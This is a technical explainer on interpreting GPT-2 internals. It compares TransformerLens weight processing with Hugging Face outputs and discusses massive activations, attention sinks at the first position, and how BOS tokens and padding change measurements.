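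This reasoning assumes that a researcher judges a massive activation by its absolute size. A relative cut-off can give a different answer. Suppose a researcher counts any coordinate more than 1,000 times the median size as massive. If the raw spike is 3,000 and the other coordinates are scattered around zero with a median size of 1, the spike counts as massive. After centring, most of the other coordinates lie near −3.9, so the median size rises to about 3.9 and the spike, now only about 770 times the median, no longer counts. In any 768-coordinate vector with mean zero, the other 767 coordinates add up to minus the spike, so the spike can never be more than 767 times their average size.

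Subtracting the mean can also change how the small coordinates rank by absolute value. If three of them have raw values of 5, −3 and 2, subtracting the position's mean of 3.9 gives 1.1, −6.9 and −1.9, so the coordinate that had the largest absolute value of the three now has the smallest. Ranking by signed value within one position gives the same order in both cases, because every coordinate is reduced by the same amount. But ranking one coordinate's values across positions can give a different order, because each position has a different mean.

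LayerNorm's division then reduces the spike to 27.7 with either set of weights. No coordinate of the normalised vector can exceed √767, or about 27.695, because the vector has length √768 and mean zero. The idealised spike reaches this limit whether its height is 300 or 300,000, ignoring the tiny constant under the square root. A researcher who records only LayerNorm outputs therefore can't tell how large the original activation was. The separate hook `hook_scale` keeps that information by recording the standard deviation, which is about 108 here.

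### Cosine similarities and ordinary positions

Researchers often compare two residual-stream vectors by their cosine similarity. The effect of centring depends on how large each vector's mean is relative to its standard deviation. If `r = μ/σ` for each vector, then

`cos_raw = (cos_processed + r_x r_y) / √((1 + r_x²)(1 + r_y²))`

For the spike, `r` is 3.9 / 108.2 = 0.036. Removing the mean changes the spike's similarity to another vector with an equally small ratio by less than 0.003. The mean is small compared with the spike, though it may be larger than most other coordinates.

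The comparison is much less safe if the researcher first removes the spike to see what else the vector contains. In the processed vector, the other 767 coordinates all include an offset of −3.9, which the spike no longer balances. Suppose two texts produce vectors with the same spike at position 0, but the other coordinates are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 4. After the spike is removed, the cosine similarity is about 0 with raw weights, but about 3.9² / (3.9² + 4²) = 0.49 with processed weights, because both vectors contain the same offset. The researcher would find a shared direction at position 0 that comes entirely from subtracting the mean before removing the spike. Subtracting the mean again afterwards eliminates it.

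At ordinary positions there may be no spike, and the question is how far the mean departs from zero in GPT-2. The published angles described earlier come from GPT-J, Pythia and Llama-3, whose hidden vectors were nearly perpendicular to the all-ones direction. If GPT-2's coordinates behaved like 768 unrelated numbers scattered around zero, `r` would typically be about 1/√768, again 0.036, and centring would shorten the vectors by less than 0.1%. That is a baseline from chance and not a measurement of GPT-2. For a Hugging Face hidden state `h`, a researcher can measure the ratio directly:

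`h.mean(-1) / h.std(-1)`

If the result were 0.2 at most positions, centring would shorten those vectors by about 2%, and two vectors with a similarity of 0 after processing would have a raw similarity of 0.04. This difference could affect a careful comparison of directions, but it wouldn't produce a visible anomaly in an ordinary plot.

### LayerNorm output with and without its scale

The largest differences for a fixed input can occur in the LayerNorm output. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026), the class that replaces LayerNorm after folding has no learned parameters and passes the centred and normalised vector straight to `hook_normalized`. A developer's comment describes the recorded vector as having "std 1 and mean 0". Hugging Face's LayerNorm also multiplies by `w` and adds `b`, so its output generally has neither property.

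The coordinate with the largest magnitude can differ between the two outputs. In the three-number example, it was the first coordinate of the raw LayerNorm output, (−1.852, 0.537, 0.694), but the third coordinate of the folded output, (−0.926, −0.463, 1.389). A search for outlier coordinates would therefore pick out different ones, although the next linear layer produces the same number in both cases.

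This matters for massive activations because the learned scale can damp or enlarge them before an attention head or MLP reads the stream. At the spike's coordinate *k*, the raw output is

`27.7 · w[k] + b[k]`

Suppose the bias is zero and the typical scale is 0.45, roughly where the values cluster in block 5 of GPT-2 medium. The raw output contains a spike of 12.5 if `w[k]` is also 0.45, but only 1.4 if `w[k]` is 0.05. The folded output shows 27.7 in both cases, because folding has moved the multiplication by `w[k]` into row *k* of the reading matrix. Someone looking only at the folded output could overestimate how strongly the next layer responds to the spike.

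Plots from GPT-2 medium give some reason to suspect that GPT-2's own LayerNorm scales damp its largest coordinates, since a few scale values there are close to zero. But a distribution of scales doesn't show which coordinates those values belong to, and the effect could differ between the two LayerNorms in a layer and between layers. With the Hugging Face model, a researcher can compare the weight at the spike's coordinate, `transformer.h[i].ln_1.weight[k]`, with the median of all 768 weights in that LayerNorm, and repeat this for `ln_2` and `ln_f`. A value well below the median means that the LayerNorm damps the spike relative to the other coordinates, and a value well above it means that the LayerNorm amplifies the spike relative to them. This comparison isn't possible with the processed model, because its LayerNorms no longer have weights.

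Even strong damping might not stop the spike from being the largest scaled coordinate. After normalisation, the other coordinates are at −0.036, which is 767 times smaller in magnitude than the spike, so `w[k]` would have to be 767 times smaller than the other scales to close the gap. The learned bias `b` can matter more. A scale of 0.45 reduces the other coordinates to a magnitude of about 0.016, so if typical entries of `b` were 0.05, they would be larger than those coordinates. The raw output at that position would then consist of the spike and a fixed pattern set by `b`, while the folded output would show the spike on an almost flat background.

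The developers also warn against leaving LayerNorm out altogether, for instance by calculating the MLP neurons' inputs as `resid_mid @ W_in`. They call this an acceptable approximation in general, but it would be a poor one at the idealised spike, because skipping the division makes the spike's contribution about 108 times too large.

### Why Hugging Face's last hidden state looks too small

Another apparent anomaly occurs even without weight processing. With `output_hidden_states=True`, Hugging Face returns 13 entries for GPT-2 small, numbered from 0, with one for the embeddings and one for each of the 12 layers. If a researcher plots the vector lengths, the length at position 0 can be very large through entry 11 and then drop sharply at entry 12, as though the last layer had erased the massive activation.

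In a forum thread called *Last layer hidden state*, a user of Transformers 3.1.0 asks whether the last entry in GPT-2's list of hidden states comes before or after the final LayerNorm, `ln_f`. In that release it comes after, according to the code in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* from the same period. The loop over layers saves the residual stream just before each layer runs, and the model then applies `ln_f` before saving the last entry. The list therefore omits the residual stream between the twelfth layer and `ln_f`.

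The forward pass in TransformerLens keeps the two stages separate. The last layer returns the residual stream, which `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` records, and `ln_final` acts afterwards. The correct correspondence with raw weights is therefore:

| Hugging Face | What it contains | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|
| `hidden_states[0]` | Sum of the embeddings | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` |
| `hidden_states[1]` to `hidden_states[11]` | Residual stream after each of the first 11 layers | `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` to `blocks.10.hook_resid_post` |
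| Not in the list | Residual stream after the twelfth layer | `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` |
| `hidden_states[12]` | Output of the final LayerNorm | Output of `ln_final` |

The TransformerLens debugging guide pairs `hook_resid_post` at every layer `i` with `hidden_states[i+1]`. In this release of Hugging Face, that pairing works for the first 11 layers of GPT-2 small but not for the last.

With a scale of 1 and no bias, the idealised spike would fall from 3,000 to 27.7 at the last entry, a factor of 108. Vectors at every other position would also have length 27.7, so position 0 would no longer stand out by size. GPT-2's learned scale and bias change these figures, but LayerNorm still removes the difference in size between the incoming vectors. The last layer may also shrink the activation before the final LayerNorm. Comparing `blocks.11.hook_resid_pre` with `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` shows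 whether it does, because both hooks record the stream before that LayerNorm.

Later Hugging Face releases collect these states differently. Hugging Face's *model output tracing* describes a system that attaches hooks to a model's layers and collects their outputs. A hook on the twelfth layer would by itself capture the stream before `ln_f`, so the old behaviour depends on whether the library replaces that final entry. The developers warn in Hugging Face's *Model outputs* that some models normalise the last hidden state, while Hugging Face's *GPT-2* describes the entries as layer outputs without mentioning the final LayerNorm. It is safer to test the installed version. For a `GPT2LMHeadModel` and its output `out`, this line is true if the final LayerNorm has already acted:

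`torch.allclose(model.lm_head(out.hidden_states[-1]), out.logits, atol=1e-3)`

The test works because `lm_head`, Hugging Face's name for the unembedding, turns the output of `ln_f` directly into logits.

The mismatch can also distort the results of a logit lens, a technique that reads predictions from an intermediate residual-stream vector as if it were the final one. A simple implementation applies `ln_f` and `lm_head` to every hidden state. If the last entry is already normalised, it goes through `ln_f` twice. The second pass applies the learned scale and bias again, whereas repeating only the centring and division would change almost nothing. In the three-number example, the first pass gives (−1.852, 0.537, 0.694) and the second gives (−2.824, 1.639, 0.387). The last row of the logit lens can then disagree with the model's real predictions, which looks like a fault in GPT-2.

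A researcher can record the missing stream in Hugging Face by attaching a hook to the input of `transformer.ln_f`. `HookedTransformer` also returns it when called with `stop_at_layer=12`. The normalised entry alone isn't enough to reconstruct it, because undoing the scale and bias doesn't recover the stream's mean or standard deviation.

Hook placement, like the final LayerNorm, can make a recorded activation differ from a hidden state. In another forum thread, *GPT2*, a user of GPT-2 medium finds that `hidden_states[20]` doesn't match the output of a hook in the twentieth of its 24 layers. The index is correct, since entry 0 holds the embeddings. However, the hook is on `transformer.h.19.mlp.dropout`, so it records the MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream, while the hidden state is the stream after that addition.

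## Is GPT-2's unusual first position real?

GPT-2 small has an attention sink and a massive activation at position 0 with both raw and processed weights. This is expected from the algebra, because processing leaves attention patterns unchanged and barely changes a large spike. Experiments on the model support this. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) uses the Hugging Face checkpoint and mentions no weight processing. An earlier analysis, which the paper discusses as close to its own, appears to have used processed weights, since it lists GPT-2's normalisation as `LayerNormPre`, the TransformerLens name for a LayerNorm without its learned scale and bias. Both analyses find the sink and single out coordinate 447 of the residual stream.

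### Attention to position 0 in 300 texts

Ran-Milo and colleagues took 100 texts from each of three datasets: film-review sentences, school mathematics problems and programming tasks. They kept only texts with at least 40 tokens and cut each to exactly 40. They measured how much attention the tokens at positions 20 to 39 gave to position 0. Earlier tokens have few positions to attend to, so including them would have inflated the result. The average covers every head in the fourth to eleventh of the 12 layers, because sinks are weaker in the first three layers and the last.

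The result was 0.563, so more than half of the attention went to position 0. If each token spread its attention evenly over the positions available to it, position 0 would receive 1/21 of the attention from the token at position 20, 1/40 from the token at position 39, and an average of 0.034 across positions 20 to 39. The measured value is more than 16 times that average.

The researchers call whatever token is at position 0 the "BOS token", but they don't specify in their description of the set-up whether they added an end-of-text token. With the default Hugging Face tokenizer, position 0 would hold the first ordinary token of each text. Their conclusion depends little on this, because the sink remained when they erased that token's embedding.

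### From position embedding to attention sink

The circuit begins with the position embedding. GPT-2 adds the same vector, `W_pos[0]`, at position 0 of every text. The first layer's MLP turns this vector into one with a few very large coordinates. Ran-Milo and colleagues approximate the result by passing the position embedding through that MLP alone and adding the original embedding back:

`EPE[i] = MLP(W_pos[i]) + W_pos[i]`

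They call this the effective positional encoding. At position 0, its coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean absolute value.

This approximation leaves out the token embedding, the first attention step and normalisation. To test it, the researchers ran the MLP on a token's embedding with and without the position embedding, and compared the difference in output with `EPE`. At position 0 the cosine similarity was above 0.99. When they compared `EPE[0]` with the position signal from the whole first layer, including attention and normalisation, the median similarity fell to 0.76. The formula therefore gives most of the signal's direction, but the omitted steps also affect it.

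The next part of the circuit is in the attention scores of later layers. If `n_i` is the LayerNorm output at position *i*, the score for a query at *i* and a key at *j* expands to

`8 · score = (n_i W_Q)·(n_j W_K) + (n_i W_Q)·b_K + b_Q·(n_j W_K) + b_Q·b_K`

The two terms that contain `b_K` are the same for every key position, so they cancel in the softmax. The term `b_Q·(n_j W_K)` depends on the key position but not on the query. If it is large at one position, that position gets a higher score from every query that can attend to it, whatever the text is about. (After LayerNorm folding, `b_Q` also includes the LayerNorm bias multiplied by `W_Q`.)

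Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this term was much larger at position 0 than elsewhere. When they multiplied `EPE[0]` by a head's key matrix, the result usually pointed in a similar direction to the head's query bias, while the results for other positions tended to point away from it. The match is also visible in individual coordinates, as the product of `b_Q` with a row of `W_K` tends to be largest in magnitude for the three rows that read coordinates 138, 378 and 447.

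A rough calculation shows that this doesn't require enormous weights. Suppose a query at position 30 has equal scores for positions 1 to 30. To give position 0 a weight of 0.56, its score must be higher by

`ln(30 × 0.56 / 0.44) = 3.64`

or 29.1 before the division by 8. The idealised spike of 3,000 becomes 27.7 after LayerNorm's centring and division. If that one coordinate produced the whole advantage, the product of `b_Q` with its row of the folded `W_K` would need to be only about 1.05.

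### Testing the circuit by intervention

Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of the computation at a time and remeasured attention to position 0. The margins of error (two standard errors) are 0.015 or smaller.

| Change to the model | Average attention to position 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Replace the position embedding at position 0 with the one for position 1 | 0.017 |
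| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 |
| Swap the `EPE` directions of positions 0 and 1 in the first MLP's output | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position-embedding directions in the same output | 0.557 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Set the parts of `W_K` that read coordinates 138, 378 and 447 to zero | 0.367 |
| Set three random parts of `W_K` of the same size to zero | 0.563 |

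The clearest result is that the sink in these texts depends on the position signal and hardly at all on the first token's own embedding. Erasing the token embedding changes almost nothing, while replacing one position embedding leaves the first position with half the attention it would get from an even spread.

Replacing the position embedding destroys the sink, but swapping the raw position-embedding directions in the MLP's output leaves it intact. These two rows seem to contradict each other, but the changes are made at different points. The replacement happens before the first layer, so the MLP never receives the signal for position 0. The swap happens after the MLP has already transformed that signal.

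For the swap, the researchers measured how much of the output at position 0 lay along one direction, then exchanged that amount between positions 0 and 1. Doing this with the `EPE` directions removed the sink from position 0 and, they report, moved it to position 1. Swapping the raw directions is a less demanding control than it appears, because the swap exchanges very little if the MLP's output contains little of the raw position embedding.

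The `EPE` swap gives better evidence for the first MLP's role than skipping all the MLPs, because it alters only one component of that MLP's output, while skipping them all damages the whole model. The researchers skipped every MLP because they had seen later ones process the position signal in a similar but weaker way.

No single change to the query biases, the MLPs or the three coordinates removes the sink. With all query biases set to zero, position 0 still gets about seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of GPT-2 must contribute.

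### Coordinate 447 with processed weights

The earlier analysis of GPT-2 small started instead with the large activation. It used short prompts that began with the end-of-text token. At position 0, coordinate 447 reached about 3,000, while activations at later positions were typically about 100 times smaller. LayerNorm reduced the spike by a factor of roughly 100, close to the 108 for the idealised spike.

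To test whether the coordinate affects attention, the analysis scaled it slightly up and down at position 0, immediately after normalisation. Scaling it up increased attention to position 0 in 99.9% of the combinations of head and query position in layers 4 to 11. Scaling it down had the opposite effect. The algebra explains what this measures. If the normalised coordinate rises by `δ`, the score for position 0 changes by

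`δ · (q_i · W_K[447]) / 8`

where `W_K[447]` is the row of the key matrix that reads the coordinate. Attention rises only when the dot product is positive, so nearly every query in those layers must have had a positive dot product with that row. This result comes from one short prompt, although the queries showed a similar alignment on a longer one.

The analysis also found that the residual streams at different later positions were often similar, with cosine similarities above 0.5. Their shared component adds a similar vector to the query at each of these positions, much like an extra query bias. This could explain some of the sink that remained when Ran-Milo and colleagues set the query biases to zero.

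### Which MLP creates the spike?

Ran-Milo and colleagues trace the large coordinates to the first layer's MLP, whereas the earlier analysis attributes the growth of coordinate 447 to the MLP in layer 2. Part of the difference comes from numbering. Ran-Milo and colleagues count layers from 1, while the earlier analysis appears to count from 0, since it treats layer 11 as the last of 12. Its layer 2 would then be the third layer, whose hooks begin with `blocks.2` in TransformerLens. Similarly, "layers 4 to 11" would mean the fourth to eleventh layers in Ran-Milo and colleagues' numbering, but the fifth to twelfth in the earlier analysis.

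Different layer numbering doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because layer 2 isn't the first layer under either system. The accounts are compatible if the first MLP creates the pattern and the third enlarges it. `EPE[0]` has outliers at the right coordinates, but the cosine similarities used to validate it measure only direction, not size. A modest first-layer signal could therefore lead to a much larger output two layers later. The comment that later MLPs process the position signal "more weakly" fits this explanation less well, unless it refers to how they process the original position embedding.

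A researcher can check this by recording coordinate 447 of `blocks.i.hook_mlp_out` at position 0 for each layer *i*, before and after swapping the `EPE` directions. If the large contribution from `blocks.2` disappears after the swap, the third MLP depends on the signal from the first. Either set of weights works, because the two versions of each MLP output differ only by a mean.

The layer where the first position's vector grows most may also vary with model size. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute the largest growth in GPT-2 medium to attention in layer 3, where the vector's length rises from about 500 to 3,600. A result about the third MLP in GPT-2 small may therefore not hold for the larger models.

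### Does the sink need a massive activation?

The massive activation contributes to GPT-2's sink, but several experiments show that a sink can exist without such a large value. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models while gradually changing each LayerNorm to divide by a fixed number instead of the standard deviation, so the resulting models no longer rescale each position separately. In GPT-2 medium, the first position's vector length then stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout the network, similar to other positions.

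The attention sink weakened much less than the activation at position 0. The proportion of heads in which the first token received at least 30% of the attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%, though Baroni and colleagues don't give the model size for this comparison. Their training also penalised differences in standard deviation between positions, which would encourage smaller activations at position 0, but they saw the same change in vector lengths without the penalty.

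Further training can reduce the spike even when LayerNorm stays in place. In the earlier analysis, continued training of the published GPT-2 small reduced the largest activation at position 0 from about 3,000 to 1,000. The author suspected that resetting the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, had contributed, but didn't establish the cause. In another experiment, the author trained a GPT-2 model from scratch, replacing the residual stream at the first position with a separate learned vector after each MLP. The values there stayed between −3 and 3, but later tokens still attended substantially to that position.

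In *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), Peng, Li and colleagues found the same separation in a model with about 1 billion parameters. They reserved 16 residual-stream coordinates for position 0 and set them to zero everywhere else. In one comparison, the proportion of heads with a sink rose from 54% to over 71%, while the activations became much smaller. The model can easily recognise position 0 from the reserved coordinates, so it no longer has to create a huge coordinate for that purpose.

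These results are consistent with LayerNorm, which makes a key depend on the vector's direction and not on its original size. A few enormous coordinates can set that direction, but a smaller vector can produce the same key if its other coordinates are small enough.

### Sinks in models without a BOS token

Attention sinks can form without a BOS token in other models, so a sink on the first ordinary word in Hugging Face doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-2 needs a BOS token that was left out. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks in models as small as Pythia-14M and on sequences of random tokens.

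Peng and colleagues measured a strong sink in Qwen3-4B, a model that doesn't use a BOS token. Across all layers, 59.5% of heads gave position 0 more than 40% of their attention on average, and from layer 16 onwards 75.4% did. The sink became prominent after layer 7, where the length of the vector at position 0 also rose sharply, so the large activation and the sink appear together in this model too.

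The mechanism can't be exactly the same in every model, because the Llama models that Peng and colleagues studied have no learned position embedding to identify the first position. They propose that these models use the causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to later tokens. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector rather than an average of several. Averages tend to be shorter because differences between the vectors partly cancel, and the MLPs can detect and amplify the longer vector at position 0. A similar process might explain why, after Ran-Milo and colleagues removed all position embeddings from GPT-2, position 0 still received about three times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, but they didn't test that explanation.

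Some models do depend on a particular first token. When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from Mistral-7B, the proportion of heads with a sink fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 93.7% to 89.4%, and almost all the decrease was in the first two layers.

Training can produce this difference. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 120 million parameters with different treatments of the BOS token. In a model trained without one, 65% of heads had a sink on ordinary text. In a model always trained with a BOS token at the start, 91% of heads had a sink when the token was present, but almost none did when the researchers removed it. Removing it also raised the model's loss from 2.69 to 7.56. GPT-2 behaved differently from this second model in tests by Ran-Milo and colleagues, where erasing the first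 token's embedding left GPT-2's sink almost unchanged.

### What could an attention sink be for?

One explanation for sinks is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, even when no earlier token is useful to it. MIT HAN Lab, which developed a method for handling very long texts by keeping the first few tokens in memory, describes sinks as places to put this unused attention. To test the role of softmax, Gu and colleagues trained models with sigmoid attention, which calculates each weight separately, so the total doesn't have to be 1. Sinks did not emerge in these models, which had up to 1 billion parameters.

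Barbero and colleagues add an explanation of why a model would benefit from leaving some heads inactive. Each attention layer mixes information across positions, and repeated mixing can make the vectors at those positions too similar. A head that attends mostly to position 0 mixes in less information from the other tokens. If the value vector at position 0 is also small, the head adds very little to the residual stream.

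They illustrate this with a head in Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends strongly to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the BOS token, whose value vector is the shortest in the example. They also changed a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much this affected the vectors at other positions. The effect was much larger without the BOS token. Removing that token also departs from Gemma's usual input format, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the sink.

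The theory predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, where each token can mix with more others. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on the same total number of tokens but varied the length of the texts. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became much more common at longer lengths, up to 2,048. The models reached similar validation losses. GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens is within the range where they found sinks, although their models used a newer architecture.

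None of this establishes what the sink does in GPT-2 small, and Ran-Milo and colleagues make no claim about its purpose. Peng and colleagues found evidence that a model can manage without a sink. They tested gated attention, which lets the model reduce an attention layer's output directly. At one training setting, 0.5% of heads in the gated model had a sink, compared with 54% in a standard model of similar size. The gated model averaged 54.6 on five benchmarks, and the standard model averaged 52.3. With five times as much training data, the two designs scored almost the same. GPT-2's attention layers lack this gate, which gives each head another way to contribute little.

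## What changes when a beginning-of-sequence token or padding is added?

GPT-2's attention sink forms at position 0 almost regardless of which token is there, so tokenisation determines which token appears to attract the attention. TransformerLens prepends the end-of-text token (id 50256) by default, while Hugging Face starts with the first token of the text.

### How a string becomes tokens

Hugging Face's *tokenizer config*, a copy of GPT-2's tokenizer settings, lists the end-of-text token as the beginning-of-sequence (BOS), end-of-sequence and unknown token. Listing a BOS token doesn't make the tokenizer insert it. Many tokenizers add their special tokens when a user passes `add_special_tokens=True`, but GPT-2's fast tokenizer ignores this option. Users who want a BOS token usually add the end-of-text token to the start of the text by hand.

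In TransformerLens, the BOS setting affects model methods such as `to_tokens` and the forward pass, but only when the input is a string. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* passes most of its example texts as strings, so they start with the end-of-text token, which GPT-2 uses as BOS. To search for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to what followed its earlier copy, the notebook passes random token ids as a tensor, so position 0 holds a random token.

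A user can also call the attached tokenizer directly, as `model.tokenizer(text)`. This bypasses the `prepend_bos` option, and the result depends on the tokenizer's own settings. TransformerLens keeps a record of those settings in `model.cfg.tokenizer_prepends_bos`, which its methods use to add or remove a token as needed. A researcher can test the installed version by encoding an empty string:

`model.tokenizer("").input_ids`

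An empty list means that the tokenizer adds nothing, and a list containing 50256 means that it adds a BOS token. The code in PyTorch's *hf tokenizer* uses the same test to avoid adding a second BOS token to text that already has one. If the list is empty, these two calls give GPT-2 different inputs:

`model(text)`

`model(model.tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt").input_ids)`

The first adds a BOS token because it receives a string. The second receives a tensor and leaves it alone.

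The same prompt can produce a different continuation after a move from `HookedTransformer` to the version 3 bridge, even with greedy decoding, because `HookedTransformer` applies its BOS default in `generate()` and the bridge doesn't. The bridge's `generate()` can also return activations with `return_cache=True`, which the TransformerLens documentation describes as identical to the result of `run_with_cache(output)`. If `output` is a string, that call would normally add a BOS token that wasn't present during generation. Returning tokens with `return_type="tokens"` avoids this.

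### One sentence, two sets of positions

The sentence "The cat sat on the mat." has seven tokens under Hugging Face and eight under TransformerLens:

| Token | Id | Position in Hugging Face | Position in TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text | 50256 | Absent | 0 |
| "The" | 464 | 0 | 1 |
| " cat" | 3797 | 1 | 2 |
| " sat" | 3332 | 2 | 3 |
| " on" | 319 | 3 | 4 |
| " the" | 262 | 4 | 5 |
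| " mat" | 2603 | 5 | 6 |
| "." | 13 | 6 | 7 |

Adding a beginning-of-sequence token gives each word a different position embedding, so all later activations can differ. The demo notebook gives a probability of 11.98% that " The" comes after its example sentence. A Hugging Face user who passes the same string with default settings shouldn't expect to reproduce that figure, because GPT-2 receives the sequence without the added token.

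An attention plot changes more visibly. Under Hugging Face, the strong column at position 0 carries the label "The". Readers are more likely to misread that column as meaningful when the text opens with a name. In a prompt that begins with "Claire" and asks who received a bottle of milk, heavy attention from the last word to the first looks like GPT-2 retrieving the answer. Some of that attention may be retrieval, but much of it could be the attention sink.

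Adding the BOS token roughly separates the two. The sink moves to the end-of-text token, and any attention that stays on the name is more likely to depend on the name. *the curious case of the bos token*, the analysis that scaled coordinate 447, reports that the added token often received more than half of the attention from later positions. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured a similar share on average, and it hardly depended on the first token's embedding. Prepending the end-of-text token therefore seems to move GPT-2's sink without making it much stronger.

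### How much can the predictions change?

TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-sequence token by default because, according to its developers, models lose information from the first token. This loss matters most in short prompts. One odd position hardly matters in the sequences of over 1,000 tokens that GPT-2 was trained on, but it makes up 14% of a seven-token prompt.

They illustrate the cost with a prompt that starts "Claire and Mary went to the shops" and ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next token is " Claire". The notebook reports the logit of " Claire" minus the logit of " Mary", a difference that centring the unembedding leaves unchanged:

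| Input | Logit difference | Odds of " Claire" against " Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| With a BOS token | 6.754 | About 860 to 1 |
| Without a BOS token | 2.782 | About 16 to 1 |

GPT-2 prefers the right name with or without the BOS token, but the odds fall by a factor of about 53 when the token is left out. An interpretability study that omits the token would therefore have a much smaller logit difference to explain.

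The comparison simultaneously introduces the end-of-text token, moves the name away from position 0, and gives every word a new position embedding. A useful control would put a different dispensable token, such as a full stop, in front of the name. If the difference stayed near 6.75, most of the benefit would come from moving the name rather than from the end-of-text token itself. The developers also used only one prompt, and chose one with a name in the most vulnerable position. The example shows that the effect can be large, but is weak evidence of its average size.

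Comparing the average loss over many texts would give a better estimate, but only if both averages cover the same predictions. Without a BOS token, "The cat sat on the mat." provides six predictions, from " cat" to the full stop. With one, GPT-2 also predicts "The" from the end-of-text token, which makes seven. Suppose the six shared predictions have an average loss of 4.0 in both runs and the extra one has a loss of 3.0. Adding the BOS token then appears to improve the average from 4.0 to 3.86, even though the average loss on the shared predictions is the same. To compare the same predictions, a researcher should request `loss_per_token=True` and drop the first entry from the run with the BOS token.

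### What does the end-of-text token mean to GPT-2?

The TransformerLens documentation lists GPT-2 as a model trained without a BOS token, but its training data may still have contained the end-of-text token. Language-model developers commonly join training documents into one long stream, with a marker between them, and cut the stream into blocks. If OpenAI did this for GPT-2, the end-of-text token would have appeared between documents, and only occasionally at the start of a block.

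GPT-2's predictions support this account indirectly. Lightrun's *gpt2 build inputs with special tokens lacking bos and eos tokens*, a copy of a GitHub discussion, lists the 20 most likely tokens after a lone end-of-text token. They include a line break, an opening quotation mark, and the words "The", "A", "In", "It", "This" and "We", which are capitalised and have no leading space, unlike most words in running text. GPT-2 has evidently learned to predict the start of a new text after this token.

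If the average document were 1,000 tokens long, about one token in 1,000 would be an end-of-text token, and about one training block in 1,000 would start with one. The other blocks would start with whatever token followed the cut. An attention sink tied to one particular first token would therefore have been of little use to GPT-2, which fits the finding that its sink depends on the position embedding.

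The sink argument doesn't account for the token's meaning. Prepending the token signals to GPT-2 that the next word opens a document, which is accurate for a complete article but misleading for a paragraph from the middle of one.

### When should a researcher add it?

Neel Nanda writes in the demo notebook that he has gone back and forth on the default and considers it "a bit of a hack". The better choice depends on the task:

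| Task | BOS token | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing how GPT-2 solves a short prompt | Add it | The first word no longer has to serve as the sink |
| Scoring a complete document | Usually add it | GPT-2 has learned that texts start after this token |
| Scoring an excerpt from the middle of a document | Supply earlier text instead, and ignore the results there | The earlier text gives a truthful context and holds the sink |
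| Reproducing a result or studying an application | Match the original input | A different first token gives a different computation |
| Studying the sink itself | Run both versions | The comparison separates the position from the token |
| Tokenising an answer or part of a prompt | Leave it out | It would insert a document boundary into the text |

The last row covers the easy mistake of tokenising two pieces of text, such as "The cat sat on the" and " mat", separately with the default setting and then joining the results. This puts an end-of-text token between " the" and " mat", so GPT-2 scores " mat" as the first word of a new document. Passing `prepend_bos=False` for the second piece prevents this.

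Adding a BOS token causes a smaller problem for long texts. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, which leaves 1,023 for the text. By default, `to_tokens` truncates longer inputs without raising an error, so a text of exactly 1,024 tokens would lose its last one.

### Padding with the same token

To run texts of unequal length in one batch, a researcher has to pad the shorter ones. The GPT-2 settings don't list a padding token, so researchers usually use the end-of-text token, as does TransformerLens. The same token id, 50256, can then mark the beginning of a text, its end and the padding around it.

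The demo notebook pads "The cat sat on the mat." on the right to match a longer sentence that ends "really hard.":

| Column | Shorter sentence | Longer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | End-of-text (BOS) | End-of-text (BOS) |
| 1 to 6 | "The" to " mat" | "The" to " mat" |
| 7 | "." | " really" |
| 8 | End-of-text (padding) | " hard" |
| 9 | End-of-text (padding) | "." |

GPT-2 never attends to later positions, so the padding can't affect any of the real words, even without an attention mask (a list of ones and zeros that marks which positions to use and which to hide). But it can still distort what the researcher measures. `logits[:, -1]` gives the prediction after the last padding token for the shorter sentence and after the full stop for the longer one. An average over all positions includes the padding. The loss for the shorter sentence has nine terms, and in two of them the "correct" next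 token is padding.

Padding on the left puts the last real token of every text in the final column, which is why the bridge forces it when it generates text for a batch. But now the real words come after the padding and can attend to it. GPT-2 needs a mask to prevent this, and it also needs corrected position numbers. For the shorter sentence:

| Column | Token | Mask | Position if numbered by column | Correct position |
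|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | End-of-text (padding) | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | End-of-text (padding) | 0 | 1 | None |
| 2 | End-of-text (BOS) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | "The" | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | " cat" | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | "." | 1 | 9 | 7 |

If the attention mask is missing, GPT-2 reads three end-of-text tokens before the sentence: two for padding and one for BOS. The attention sink should form on the padding in column 0, so someone who looks for it on the BOS token in column 2 may conclude that this text has no sink.

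A subtler error can occur when the attention mask is correct but the positions are not adjusted for padding. The BOS token then receives the embedding for position 2, and no visible token receives the embedding for position 0. Ran-Milo and colleagues almost eliminated the attention sink with a similar change, replacing the first position embedding with the second. The sink could therefore almost vanish from the shorter texts in a left-padded batch but remain in the longest, which has no padding. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that attention sinks depend on text length.

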